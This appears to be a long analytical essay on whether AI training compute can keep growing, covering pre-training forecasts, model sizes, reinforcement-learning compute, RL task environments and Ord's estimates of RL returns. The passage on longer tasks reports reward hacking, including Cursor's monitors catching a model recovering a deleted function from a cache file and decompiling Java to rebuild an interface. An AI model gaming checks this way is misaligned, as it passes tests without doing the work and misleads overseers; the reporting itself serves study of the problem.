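By You's estimates, a run of 1e27 FLOP would have used at least 40% of OpenAI's chips in early 2025. Altman expected to have more than a million chips by the end of 2025, according to Transformer. The same run would then use a fifth of the total, which is much easier to justify.

*Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* describes another delay, which comes after training. A company that has trained a very large model still has to serve it to millions of people, and chips that are good enough for training may be bad at this. When a model writes, the chips repeatedly read its parameters from memory. They do this efficiently when the whole model fits into one group of chips with links so fast that they work almost as a single machine. The eight-chip Nvidia servers common in 2024 each have between 0.6 and 1.4 terabytes of memory, which is too little for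 a model with several trillion parameters at one byte per parameter. The developer can spread the model over several servers, but then it is slow or expensive to run.

Nvidia addressed this with the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked chips with 14 terabytes of memory. It came out in 2024, but Nesov expected companies to have it in gigawatt quantities only in 2026, because factories and construction crews need a year or two to produce the bulk of any new system. Google's own chips and Amazon's Trainium chips were available sooner, in linked groups with 8 and 6 terabytes respectively. Google and Anthropic had access to these and OpenAI largely didn't, which Nesov says is why OpenAI kept the smaller GPT-5 as its main model.

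GPT-4 finished training in 2022 on about 2e25 FLOP. The first clusters of 100,000 H100 chips opened in 2024, at a cost of $4 billion to $5 billion each, and GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 were trained on clusters of that size with around 3e26 FLOP. Neither model got the full benefit of the new RL methods, and OpenAI had no cheap way to serve GPT-4.5. Nesov thinks it took until late 2025 for companies to release models that were sized for the compute of 2024, had contemporary RL and ran on hardware suited to them. On this view, pre-training seemed disappointing until then mostly because people were judging it by models sized for the clusters of 2022.

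A reader objected that good engineering might overcome the memory limit, since the Chinese developer DeepSeek serves its V3 model on groups of at least 320 chips across 40 servers, with perhaps 25 terabytes of memory in total. Nesov thinks DeepSeek accepted restrictions on the model's design that probably wouldn't work for the largest models. He may be right, but the leading companies don't publish how they serve their models, so this part of the argument rests on an informed guess.

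His forecasts apply the same reasoning to future runs. They assume that a developer uses part of its computing capacity for a three-month run, with the chips at 40% of their peak speed, and that about 200 trillion tokens of distinct data exist. He expects models to use only one eighth of their parameters for each token in 2026 and one thirtieth from 2028, so his figures for total parameters are far higher than those for active parameters.

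| Model of | Power for pre-training | Pre-training compute (FLOP) | Active parameters | Total parameters | Ideal number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 1.3e27 | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion | 160 trillion |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 2e28 | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion | 900 trillion |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2e29 | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 3,000 trillion |

The figure for 2026 is about 65 times GPT-4's compute, or fourfold growth a year since GPT-4's release. Growth stays just under fourfold a year from 2026 to 2028, at the bottom of Epoch AI's range for the old trend, then drops to 2.2 times a year. So even the most detailed case for pre-training is for two or three more years of fast growth, followed by much slower growth.

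Money is the main reason for the slowdown. In an earlier calculation, Nesov put the cost of OpenAI's 2026 site in Abilene, Texas, at $22 billion to $35 billion. Staying on the growth trend would have required a $150 billion training system in 2028 and a $900 billion one in 2030. Once spending stops rising, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, a rate he put at 2.2 times every two years.

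He also guesses how much the extra compute would improve the model. The 2028 model has 15 times the compute of the 2026 model, and using a smaller share of its parameters for each token should make that equivalent to 30 times. A shortage of data then reduces this to perhaps 20 times. He thinks the improvement might be about as large as the one from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Mythos 5. The next step, to 2031, would be around two thirds of that size on a logarithmic scale.

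The near-term part of the forecast seems to have held up reasonably well. You had expected no run of 1e27 FLOP before 2027, while Nesov's assumptions allow one in 2026 on 200,000 H100s. The difference comes largely from his assumption that developers now train with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the speed of the chips. GPT-6 Astra, at an estimated 9.4e26 FLOP in September 2026, is close to his figure, although the estimate for Astra includes RL. His record on model size is weaker. He once thought flagship models might have tens of trillions of parameters by the end of 2026, and his later estimate is 10 trillion.

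### Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

If Nesov is right, some of the models released since late 2025 should have come from much larger pre-training runs. Three are commonly cited as examples, but Google and Anthropic have not published parameter counts or compute figures for any of them.

Google's November 2025 statements about Gemini 3 Pro are the clearest on pre-training. Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini team, credited the model to improvements in both pre-training and post-training. He wrote that the team had never seen a larger jump in pre-training than the one from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3, and that there were no walls in sight. The Information also attributed Gemini 3's quality to pre-training and added that OpenAI had recently struggled in this area. This gives some support, from a source other than SemiAnalysis, to the account of failed runs at OpenAI, but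 it adds no further detail.

Vinyals wrote about better pre-training, however, so it is an inference that the model is larger. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, reproduces Vinyals's post and takes it as confirmation that Gemini 3 is much larger than its predecessor. His more interesting reason is that on a test of factual knowledge, the accuracy of models with published sizes rises with their number of parameters, and Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was very high. This makes sense, because a model stores facts in its parameters, and post-training adds relatively few. But Google could also have raised the score with better data, and a relationship among openly published models may not hold for a model trained with Google's methods. I think the score is decent evidence that the model is large, but weak evidence of how large.

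There is much less evidence about whether Opus 4.5 was a larger pre-training run. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* covers its coding ability and its price of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* notes that this was a third of the previous Opus price and that Anthropic disclosed neither the parameter count nor the architecture. In the interview already mentioned, Douglas rejected the idea that pre-training was saturated and pointed to Google's success with Gemini 3, but the summary contains no statement from him that Opus 4.5 was a larger run.

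Nesov nevertheless puts Opus 4.5 at multiple trillions of parameters. He argues that the price cut doesn't count against this, because Anthropic could have made the same large model much cheaper by moving it to chips with more shared memory. That could well be what happened, but a smaller model would also explain the lower price. Since the price cut doesn't show which explanation is right, Opus 4.5 should count as only weak evidence in the argument.

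In early 2025, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars and was not a 1e26 FLOP model, but that future models would be much bigger. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted Mollick's note on his blog.

Mythos Preview, from April 2026, is the best candidate for a larger pre-training run. According to leaked information described in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic placed the model in a new tier, Capybara, whose models were larger and smarter than the Opus models. The website Miraflow quotes Anthropic as calling the model "very expensive to serve" and repeats a rumor, without evidence from Anthropic, that it has 10 trillion parameters. Anthropic's system card, which reports its safety tests, describes a large increase in capabilities.

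That increase was unusual even for Anthropic. On the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview about 161 two months later. A gain of that size had previously taken about half a year. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend. If a general improvement in Anthropic's methods had produced the jump, Opus 4.7 might have shared more of it, which suggests that the cause was specific to the larger model. However, Opus 4.7 may have been too far along in development to benefit.

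Anthropic said the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research". It was addressing whether AI systems had done the work, so this doesn't rule out a larger run. But the company also declined to give details of "the advance" because they were sensitive, which sounds more like a new method than a bigger cluster, though Mythos Preview may well have involved both.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt speculated that the Mythos Preview run took around 1e27 FLOP, based on how much compute Anthropic had. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that this is roughly what Epoch AI's long-run trend would imply for a leading model at that date. If Greenblatt is right, Anthropic had been below the trend and Mythos Preview brought it back. That would also suggest a one-time jump, with later models improving more slowly.

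The other way to estimate the model's size is from its price, but this is poor evidence. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6, and some people concluded that the model was about five times larger. However, the cost of a token depends mainly on the active parameters and hardly at all on the total, provided the chips have enough shared memory. A company with scarce chips and no close competitor can also charge well above cost. Anthropic later sold Mythos 5, a model of the same class, for $10 per million input tokens, so size estimates based on the two prices would differ by a factor of 2.5.

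A comparison of two later Anthropic models gives better evidence. The newsletter item *Claude Debuts Another Opus* recommends Claude Opus 5 for most developers over the more expensive Claude Fable 5, a publicly available model of the Mythos class, but finds Opus 5 worse at recalling facts and more prone to making them up. Kellogg's argument would lead us to expect this if Fable 5 has more parameters. The comparison also suggests that the extra size helps most with knowledge, and that a smaller model with good post-training comes close on a lot of paid work.

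### When pre-training would lead

Larger pre-training runs can restore the growth trend only if several conditions hold, the first being that big models become cheap enough to sell. Nesov estimates that his 2028 model might cost $33 per million input tokens and $165 per million output tokens, even on newer chips, though he thinks the price could be lower. GPT-4.5 failed at $150 per million output tokens. Such prices would work only if customers value each token much more than they did in early 2025, or if the model needs far fewer tokens. Mythos Preview and the token savings of Opus 4.5 are encouraging on both counts, but neither has shown that hundreds of millions of users can be served this way. Developers could avoid the problem by keeping the large model in-house and distilling it into a smaller one to sell.

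The next condition is enough data. In Nesov's own table, the 2028 model would ideally train on 900 trillion tokens, four and a half times the 200 trillion he thinks exist. He makes up for the shortage by repeating the data and enlarging the model, but this loses about a third of the benefit. If the usable supply is much smaller than 200 trillion tokens, the shortage arrives sooner and more of the benefit is lost.

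Developers would apply RL to any large base model they trained, so the last condition is that the same RL produces a bigger improvement on a better base model. If it does, spending on RL makes pre-training more valuable too, and a developer has good reason to increase both. Amodei has said something similar about an earlier method, RLHF (RL from human ratings), explaining that Anthropic's founders scaled models up because smaller ones "weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of." If RL works about as well on a small base model, most of the money spent on a larger one is wasted. Nesov writes that the quality of pre-training might matter less if RL comes to teach most of the useful capabilities directly, though developers might still need some pre-training to get RL started.

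## The case for a return through more reinforcement learning

The case for RL begins with how little of it developers used to do. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (May 2025) quotes an essay by Dario Amodei, who wrote that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains. He added that companies were working quickly to raise that spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, expect a change like the one GPT-3 brought in 2020. Developers had been fine-tuning a separate model for each narrow task, but GPT-3 could take on new tasks after a few examples because OpenAI had trained it on so much varied text. They expect RL across thousands of varied environments to have a similar effect and to take about as much compute as pre-training. All three work at Mechanize,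 which builds RL environments and would profit if they are right.

### How RL uses compute

Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning is a small example of RL training. Before each parameter update, the model attempted 64 problems eight times each. Epoch AI estimates from a graph that an attempt ran to about 10,000 tokens, which would mean about 5 million tokens per round and 460 million over 90 rounds. The 90 rounds took less than 1e20 FLOP. R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, generated about 2 trillion tokens during RL, over 4,000 times as many.

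Writing the attempts takes two operations per parameter for each token, against six for training, so it accounts for a quarter of the FLOP if the algorithm trains on every attempt. In chip time, the proportions are usually reversed. During training the whole text already exists, so the chips can process thousands of tokens at once. When the model writes, each token depends on the one before, so the chips spend much of their time rereading the model's parameters, which also makes large models expensive to serve. Developers reduce this waste by running many attempts in parallel, so that one reading of the parameters serves them all. But each attempt also needs memory for its own text so far, and long attempts soon use up what is available.

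As an illustration, if chips reached 40% of their peak speed in training and 3% when generating samples, generation would take 82% of the chip time in RL, and an hour of RL would yield about a quarter of the FLOP of an hour of pre-training. Miststack's *RL Environments* similarly puts sample generation at about 80% of compute, but that figure is second-hand and concerns RLHF. Yann Dubois, who co-leads a post-training team at OpenAI, called sampling "incredibly expensive" in an interview (The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*) but gave no percentage.

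Chips also stand idle while the longest attempts in a batch finish. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, avoids this by having some chips write attempts continuously while others train. The writing chips load updated parameters even in the middle of an attempt. With this setup, some of the text comes from an older version of the model, which can make training unstable. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to ignore a below-average attempt if the current model would have been much less likely to write it. For its next model, DeepSeek also reduced the amount of memory the chips have to read by using 4-bit numbers for most of the parameters while the model writes its attempts, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

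Generating attempts in RL is much the same job as answering users, so newer servers such as the GB200 NVL72 help with it for the reason Nesov gave when he discussed selling large models. Their larger shared memory also has room for many long attempts, so the chips do more computation each time they read the parameters. Pre-training gains less because it already keeps the chips busy. The new servers should therefore narrow the gap in useful FLOP per hour between RL and pre-training, though leading developers haven't published by how much.

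### The catch-up arithmetic

Whether growth in RL raises total training compute depends on how large RL already is. If RL makes up a share *s* of the total, and a developer multiplies it by *g* while leaving pre-training unchanged, the total grows by a factor of

1 + s(g − 1)

Tripling RL compute therefore raises total training compute by twice RL's share of that total. In the table, RL compute starts at 1% of pre-training compute and grows tenfold every four months, the rate Epoch AI cites.

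| Month | RL compute (pre-training = 100) | Total | Increase in the total from tripling RL at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | 2% |
| 4 | 10 | 110 | 18% |
| 8 | 100 | 200 | 100% |
| 12 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 182% |

In the first eight months, RL compute grows a hundredfold, but total training compute only doubles. On the trend of fivefold annual growth, the total would have grown by a factor of 2.9 in the same time. A developer could therefore expand RL very quickly while its total training compute fell behind the trend, which seems to be roughly what happened in 2024 and 2025.

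The extrapolation breaks down in the last row. Between months 8 and 12, total compute would have to grow 5.5 times, compared with the 1.7 times the trend implies, and no developer adds chips that quickly. Once RL makes up most of the total, it can grow only as fast as the whole training budget, so its growth has to drop from a thousandfold a year to perhaps four- or fivefold. Earlier, RL gave developers a way to avoid larger training budgets, but by this point it is the main reason for them.

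The starting share and the growth rate are both rough estimates. Tenfold growth in four months matches the increase from OpenAI's o1 to o3, but a single increase is weak evidence for a trend. A slower rate would delay parity without changing the pattern. At tenfold a year, RL would take two years to grow from 1% of pre-training compute to parity.

### How large RL has become

The evidence for the increase in training compute from o1 to o3 is a graph from OpenAI's launch presentation. It plots scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, against training compute, and shows the final version of o3 with ten times as much compute as o1. The presenters didn't say what kind of compute they meant. Epoch AI thinks it was RL compute alone, because the earliest version of o1 on the graph has a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scores around 25%, which a model with so little total training compute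 could hardly have done. The graph shows how much OpenAI's RL compute grew, but not its absolute amount.

R1 is the best available guide to the size of RL training runs, since it scored about as well as o1. Epoch AI estimates that its RL took about 6e23 FLOP, or 20% of the compute DeepSeek used to pre-train the base model, and cost around $1 million. That share is high partly because the base model was cheap. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* contrasts the $1 million with the tens of millions of dollars that leading developers often spent on pre-training. The same RL would have been a few percent of such a sum. SemiAnalysis estimates a similar share, under 5%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

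Other disclosures can understate how much RL a model's reasoning ability required. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) attributes 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million GPU hours, or 0.2%, to post-training. But DeepSeek distilled V3's reasoning ability from the R1 models, and the 5,000 hours exclude the RL that gave R1 that ability. Nvidia's RL on Llama-Nemotron Ultra likewise used less than 1% as much compute as the base model's pre-training. The model still matched R1 on benchmarks, but Nvidia had first fine-tuned it on R1's output. A model may therefore need little RL because the compute-intensive exploration was already done in training another model.

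By December 2025, DeepSeek was spending more than 10% as much on post-training as on pre-training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* attributes part of the gap between open models and the best closed ones to the open models' lack of post-training compute, so DeepSeek evidently thought its American competitors were spending more on it.

xAI made the boldest claim about RL at a leading developer. When it released Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI said that it had used its cluster of 200,000 GPUs to run RL "at pretraining scale". It also said that new infrastructure and algorithms had made its training six times as compute-efficient. According to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, xAI put Grok 4's RL compute at ten times Grok 3's. Its co-founder Jimmy Ba went further, and R&D World reports him as crediting the cluster with ten times more RL compute than any rival model had.

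It isn't clear what xAI meant by "scale". RL doubled Grok 4's training compute if it used as many FLOP as pre-training, but added only 25% if it used as much chip time and yielded a quarter as many FLOP per hour. Ba's comparison with other companies is even weaker evidence, because those companies hadn't published their figures. Still, the statements establish that xAI, a leading developer, had brought RL to within a small factor of pre-training by mid-2025, about when the arithmetic implied it would happen.

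The highest shares come from Cursor, which further trained Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Digital Applied (2026) quotes Cursor's Lee Robinson as saying in March 2026 that only about a quarter of the compute in Composer 2 came from the base model. For Composer 2.5, released in May, BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* describes a chart in which Cursor's own training makes up 85%. Cursor's share includes continued pre-training on code as well as RL, and the base model was small by the standards of the leading companies. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters for each token, so even 30 trillion tokens of pre-training would come to about 6e24 FLOP, less than a third of GPT-4's total. Composer 2.5 would then have taken about 4e25 FLOP altogether. Cursor's figures are good evidence that a developer can usefully spend several times a small base model's compute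 on further training, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone could do so with a base model of 5e26 FLOP.

### Building enough tasks

Pre-training uses text that people wrote for other reasons, but somebody has to build the tasks for RL. Barber and Denain gathered evidence for Epoch AI in early 2026 from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers. The typical products they describe include a copy of Airbnb's website, in which the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, and a copy of Excel, in which it must turn raw data into a table of revenue by region. A copy of an application can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often supports only one.

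Simple copies of websites cost about $20,000 each, according to Kourabi and Patel, who say OpenAI bought hundreds of them and reuses them for later models. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. Most individual tasks cost $200 to $2,000, and exclusive rights cost four or five times as much as shared ones. Specialized start-ups build many of the environments. Older data suppliers such as Mercor and Surge also build them, and can staff a large project quickly. AI developers also build their own, which avoids paying the supplier's margin and keeps their training priorities secret.

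These prices look small next to the cost of compute. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year, while OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending for 2026 was about $19 billion. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) calculate that using a single task in one training run costs $480 in compute, assuming 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at Grok 4's price of $15 per million tokens. Using the task in five runs, including research runs, costs $2,400. They argue that a developer who spends that much on running a task would be foolish to save money by using a badly made one.

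Their token price includes xAI's profit margin, so a developer's real cost is probably lower. As a rough guide, at $480 a task, a $500 million RL run needs about a million tasks. Buying them at $200 to $2,000 each would cost between $200 million and $2 billion, or a fifth of that per run if each task is used in five runs. A leading developer could afford this, at least near the bottom of the range.

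Money may not be enough, though. Barber and Denain's interviewees said the hardest part was maintaining quality while producing more tasks. Experts aren't especially hard to find, but somebody has to manage them, check their work and make sure they aren't having a language model write the tasks. Tasks also become less useful as the model improves. Developers want the model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, and they may drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

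Barnett and colleagues estimate how many tasks RL would need, measured by the time a person would take to do them. DeepSeek trained R1 on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes per problem, a person would need about six years of uninterrupted work to do them all. If the number of attempts and the reuse of tasks stayed the same, RL with 6e26 FLOP would need about 6,000 years' worth of tasks. Barnett and colleagues consider 10,000 years the right order of magnitude, and compare this to the labor that went into the video game GTA V or Windows Server 2008.

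Their proposed source is replication training, in which a model recreates existing software from a detailed specification. The grader compares the behavior of the model's program with that of the original. People have already written a vast amount of software, so developers wouldn't need to invent each task, and recreating a large program could take a model as long as a month-long human project. The three admit that comprehensive tests still take a lot of engineering, that copying software exactly is an unusual job, and that a model trained this way might remain poor at management and open-ended planning.

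One of Cursor's methods for creating training tasks, described in *Introducing Composer 2.5*, starts with a working program that has many tests. An AI agent removes a feature while keeping the rest working, and the model in training has to rebuild it and pass the tests. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for V3.2. The blog post *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* explains that generating tasks is appealing because hand-written benchmarks contain a few dozen to a few hundred tasks, which is enough to measure a model but far too few to train one.

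This growth in synthetic tasks is some evidence against Erdil and colleagues' prediction that developers would move away from generated tasks and towards spending a few thousand dollars on expert work for each task. Prices per task in early 2026 were also mostly lower than they predicted. Generating tasks has made a shortage of RL tasks less likely to stop growth completely, but only where a machine can check the result.

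### Longer tasks and less certain scores

The length of tasks affects RL compute as much as their number. Erdil and colleagues cite an Epoch AI finding that transcripts were getting about five times longer each year. If that continues, compute per task will also grow fivefold a year, and RL could follow the old growth trend without more tasks. Long tasks are therefore attractive to developers with spare compute.

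Long tasks are also harder to learn from. Dubois points out that the model often finds out whether it succeeded only at the end of a very long attempt, so each token carries little information about what went right. Cursor adds feedback at the point where a mistake occurred. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training system inserts a reminder of the available tools there and measures how the model's probabilities change. It then trains the model to match those new probabilities without the reminder.

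Reliable scoring also becomes harder. Barber and Denain's interviewees named reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly, as a top concern. If developers don't notice it, additional compute makes the model better at cheating. A coding model might look up a later version of the repository and copy the fix. While training Composer 2.5, Cursor used monitoring agents to catch the model recovering a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file and, in another case, decompiling Java code to reconstruct a missing interface.

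Much paid work has no answer that a program can check. Dubois says OpenAI has moved from optimizing for competition problems to optimizing for usefulness in messy, real work, and that collecting the right data is now a main constraint. DeepSeek gives each open-ended prompt a list of criteria and has a language model judge the attempts against it. In V4, the model being trained is also the judge, and RL improves both its judging and its answers. DeepSeek reports that this needs little human annotation. Judging with a model also takes more compute than running a test, which would increase the compute used for RL. However, the judge may miss errors because it has the same weaknesses as the model that wrote the answer, and nobody has published evidence that such scores stay reliable when RL uses as much compute as a leading pre-training run.

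Using RL for many kinds of work creates the problem Chow raised, that training in one area can make a model worse in another. DeepSeek addressed this in V4 by training separate specialist models with RL and then combining them into one. The final model writes its own attempts, and the training algorithm moves its probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist. *DeepSeek-V4* reports using more than ten specialists. With this method, a developer can expand RL in many fields in parallel, and each new field adds to the compute that goes into the final model.

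### When RL alone could restore the trend

RL could sustain the growth by itself only if it already used a large amount of compute. Suppose pre-training compute stays fixed and total compute has to grow fivefold each year. If RL starts with as much compute as pre-training, it has to grow ninefold in the first year, and it makes up 98% of the total after the second. If it starts at 10% of pre-training, it has to grow 45-fold in the first year. That is slower than tenfold every four months, but the supply of RL tasks would have to grow just as quickly as the compute.

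RL also needs more chip time for the same number of FLOP. Suppose an hour of RL yields a quarter of the FLOP of an hour of pre-training, and the two start with equal FLOP. Growing total FLOP fivefold through RL alone then takes 7.4 times the chip time. A developer who moved chips from pre-training to RL would lower its training compute, even if the model got better. Better servers would reduce the extra chip time RL needs, so RL is a more plausible route back to the trend on the new racks than on the eight-chip servers of 2024.

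The supply of tasks would have to grow about as fast as RL compute. By Barnett and colleagues' figures, increasing RL from 6e26 to 3e27 FLOP would raise the amount of human task time needed from about 6,000 to 30,000 years, and the tasks would have to be scored well enough that the model can't gain by cheating. Software might provide that much. Law, medicine and management seem unlikely to do so soon unless model judges prove reliable. The extra RL also has to improve the model enough to justify its cost, or developers will stop paying for it well before they run out of tasks.

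Cursor has gained a lot from training on top of another developer's base model, so it has more reason than most developers to rely on RL. Yet in May 2026 it announced that it was training a significantly larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

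## What reinforcement learning buys per unit of compute, and whether it needs a larger base model

Whether RL can return training compute to its earlier growth trend depends on how much each extra unit of RL compute improves a model. If the returns are poor, developers will stop adding RL soon after it uses as much compute as pre-training. If RL works well only on a strong base model, they will have to spend compute on both. Toby Ord has made the best-known pessimistic estimate of the returns, and much of the later debate responds to it.

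### Ord's reading of the OpenAI charts

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two graphs of the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. One plotted the score against RL compute, and the other against inference compute, which grows as the model thinks for longer. The compute axes had no numbers, but Ord noted in his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* that both were logarithmic and covered almost exactly a hundredfold range. His later paper, based on the essay, reproduces a labelled version of the graphs that confirms this.

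A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, which is roughly half the slope. The same improvement therefore takes twice as many tenfold increases with RL, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the compute. Comparing odds gives the same answer and avoids the distortion from scores bunching up near 0 and 100. Inference multiplied the odds of a correct solution by 16 and RL multiplied them by about 4, so RL would need another hundredfold increase to match.

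Ord checked this against the graph from OpenAI's o3 launch, where four tenfold increases in RL compute raised the score from about 26% to 88%. He also compared models at different thinking lengths. o3 had about ten times o1's RL compute, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, as his rule predicts. o3 also needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. That would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute, but OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's figure, so this comparison can't confirm the rule.

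Ord uses inference compute to compare RL with pre-training. He cites two estimates, one from a study of board games and one from Epoch AI, that matching a hundredfold increase in training compute takes roughly a thousandfold increase in inference compute. Each tenfold increase in inference corresponds to a hundredfold increase in RL, so matching a hundredfold increase in pre-training, a full GPT step, would take a million times the RL compute. For a model like Grok 4, he calculates, that would take five years of the world's electricity production.

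The 10,000-fold figure has some direct support, at least for OpenAI's early reasoning models on one competition. The millionfold figure has much weaker support, because it comes from multiplying that result by a conversion between inference and training compute taken from other systems. If a hundredfold increase in inference compute were enough to match a hundredfold increase in training compute, the RL figure would fall from a million to 10,000.

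Ord also argues that RL helps mostly by making long chains of thought useful. In his comparison of Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model it probably came from, RL improved the score somewhat at the same length, but most of the gain came from thinking about 30 times longer. Customers pay for that thinking every time they use the model. Ord therefore expected RL to stop being cheap after it grew another tenfold beyond GPT-5, though he later softened this to tenfold or hundredfold.

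### How little each attempt teaches

Ord has a possible explanation for the poor returns. During pre-training, the model sees the correct token after each prediction. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he estimates that the model can learn at most 16 bits of information from each token early on and about 3 bits for most of the run. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. As a rough check, he divides the storage capacity of GPT-4's parameters by its number of training tokens, which also gives about 3 bits per token.

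In RL with a pass-or-fail score, the model gets at most one bit of information per attempt, and it gets the full bit only when it succeeds half the time. At a 10% success rate, it gets less than half a bit on average. If an attempt runs to 10,000 tokens, the model gets under 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guesses that an attempt might run to a million tokens, which would give about a millionth of a bit per token.

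Ord warns against reading too much into these limits. A model may not learn everything available to it, partial credit can provide more than one bit, and a bit about whether a program works is worth more than a bit about the wording of a hasty internet comment. He suspects that the shortage of information limits the breadth of a model's skills more than their depth. DeepMind's game-playing systems reached superhuman levels at Go through RL, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Pre-training, by contrast, covers thousands of subjects that nobody chose to target. If he is right, RL can keep producing excellent coding and mathematics models while doing little for tasks it doesn't target.

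In the forum discussion under *How well does RL scale*, a commenter named Jacob found a gap in the argument. If RL needed 10,000 times more compute than pre-training at every stage, its curve would start further to the right but have the same slope. The slope would be shallower only if the model learned less from each unit of compute as training went on.

Ord agreed and pointed to the growing length of attempts. The average attempt by DeepSeek's R1 rose roughly linearly from about 500 tokens at the start of RL to about 9,000 after 8,000 steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps *n*, total compute grows with *n*², so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. If the score also rises with the logarithm of *n*, each tenfold increase in compute raises it half as much as it would if length stayed constant.

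This accounts for a factor of two in the number of tenfold steps, while Ord's comparison with pre-training needs a factor of three. Jacob guessed that the true factor was between 1.5 and 2. If so, matching a hundredfold increase in pre-training would take 1,000 to 10,000 times the RL compute, which is still expensive but far below a million. He also expected the slope to improve as developers spent more on good tasks, because compute had until then been much cheaper to increase than data.

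Another commenter doubted that counting bits explains much, because RL plainly accounts for more than a millionth of o3's ability, though it may have supplied only about a millionth of the information in the model's parameters.

### What Ord's critics dispute

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI accepts that RL helps largely through longer output but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. That figure rests on a few points from charts of two models, and OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently when RL was a small part of the cost. Developers have probably found better algorithms and tasks since then. They have also put much of their effort into applying RL to new kinds of work, so slow progress in mathematics might not mean that RL had stopped producing gains.

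Epoch AI also argues that long chains of thought won't stay expensive. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given ability generally falls five- to tenfold a year. Falling costs weaken Ord's point about customers' bills, but they don't make another tenfold increase in RL more effective.

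A commenter in the forum discussion thought Ord was measuring the wrong thing, because more thinking time helps any model only up to a point, and RL raises that point. The commenter added that nobody would expect GPT-4 to match GPT-5 just by thinking for longer. Ord agreed that RL makes new tasks possible, and said he was claiming only that this also requires longer thinking. That is a much weaker claim than his essay's suggestion that developers may have lost the ability to turn compute into intelligence.

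The same commenter expected the next three tenfold increases in RL compute to help at least as much as the last three. This is compatible with Ord's curve, on which every tenfold increase gives the same improvement. But the early increases added almost nothing to total training compute, while three more, starting from where RL compute equals pre-training compute, would multiply the total by about 500.

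Other critics deny that the returns to pre-training have fallen. GPT-4.5 was only half a full GPT step, so they think people should have expected a modest improvement. If they are right, Ord's figures support a return to pre-training. He estimates that a tenfold increase in pre-training is worth as much as a thousandfold increase in RL, so once the two stages use about the same amount of compute, pre-training would achieve the same gain with far less additional compute.

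### What controlled experiments have measured

Ord had to work from launch charts because developers keep their RL curves secret. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured such curves directly, using more than 400,000 GPU hours in total. Every 100 training steps, they had the model attempt 1,000 held-out problems 16 times each. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the average pass rate R as compute C increased, leaving out about the first 1,500 GPU hours:

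R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible improvement, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises. Khatri and colleagues found that this curve fitted more reliably than the power laws common in pre-training research, such as the Chinchilla formula.

Going from 20% to 80% of the possible improvement requires multiplying compute by 16^(1/B). If the scores could run from 0 to 100%, Ord's reading of the o1 chart corresponds to a B of about 0.3, since 16^(1/0.3) is roughly 10,000. Doubling B would cut the factor to about 100. One of Epoch AI's objections is that ScaleRL, Khatri and colleagues' recipe, improves more than twice as steeply as GRPO, the common method that compares each attempt with its group's average. If OpenAI has improved its methods that much since o1, Ord's estimate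 is badly out of date. However, Khatri and colleagues' experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so they show only that the choice of method can make this much difference.

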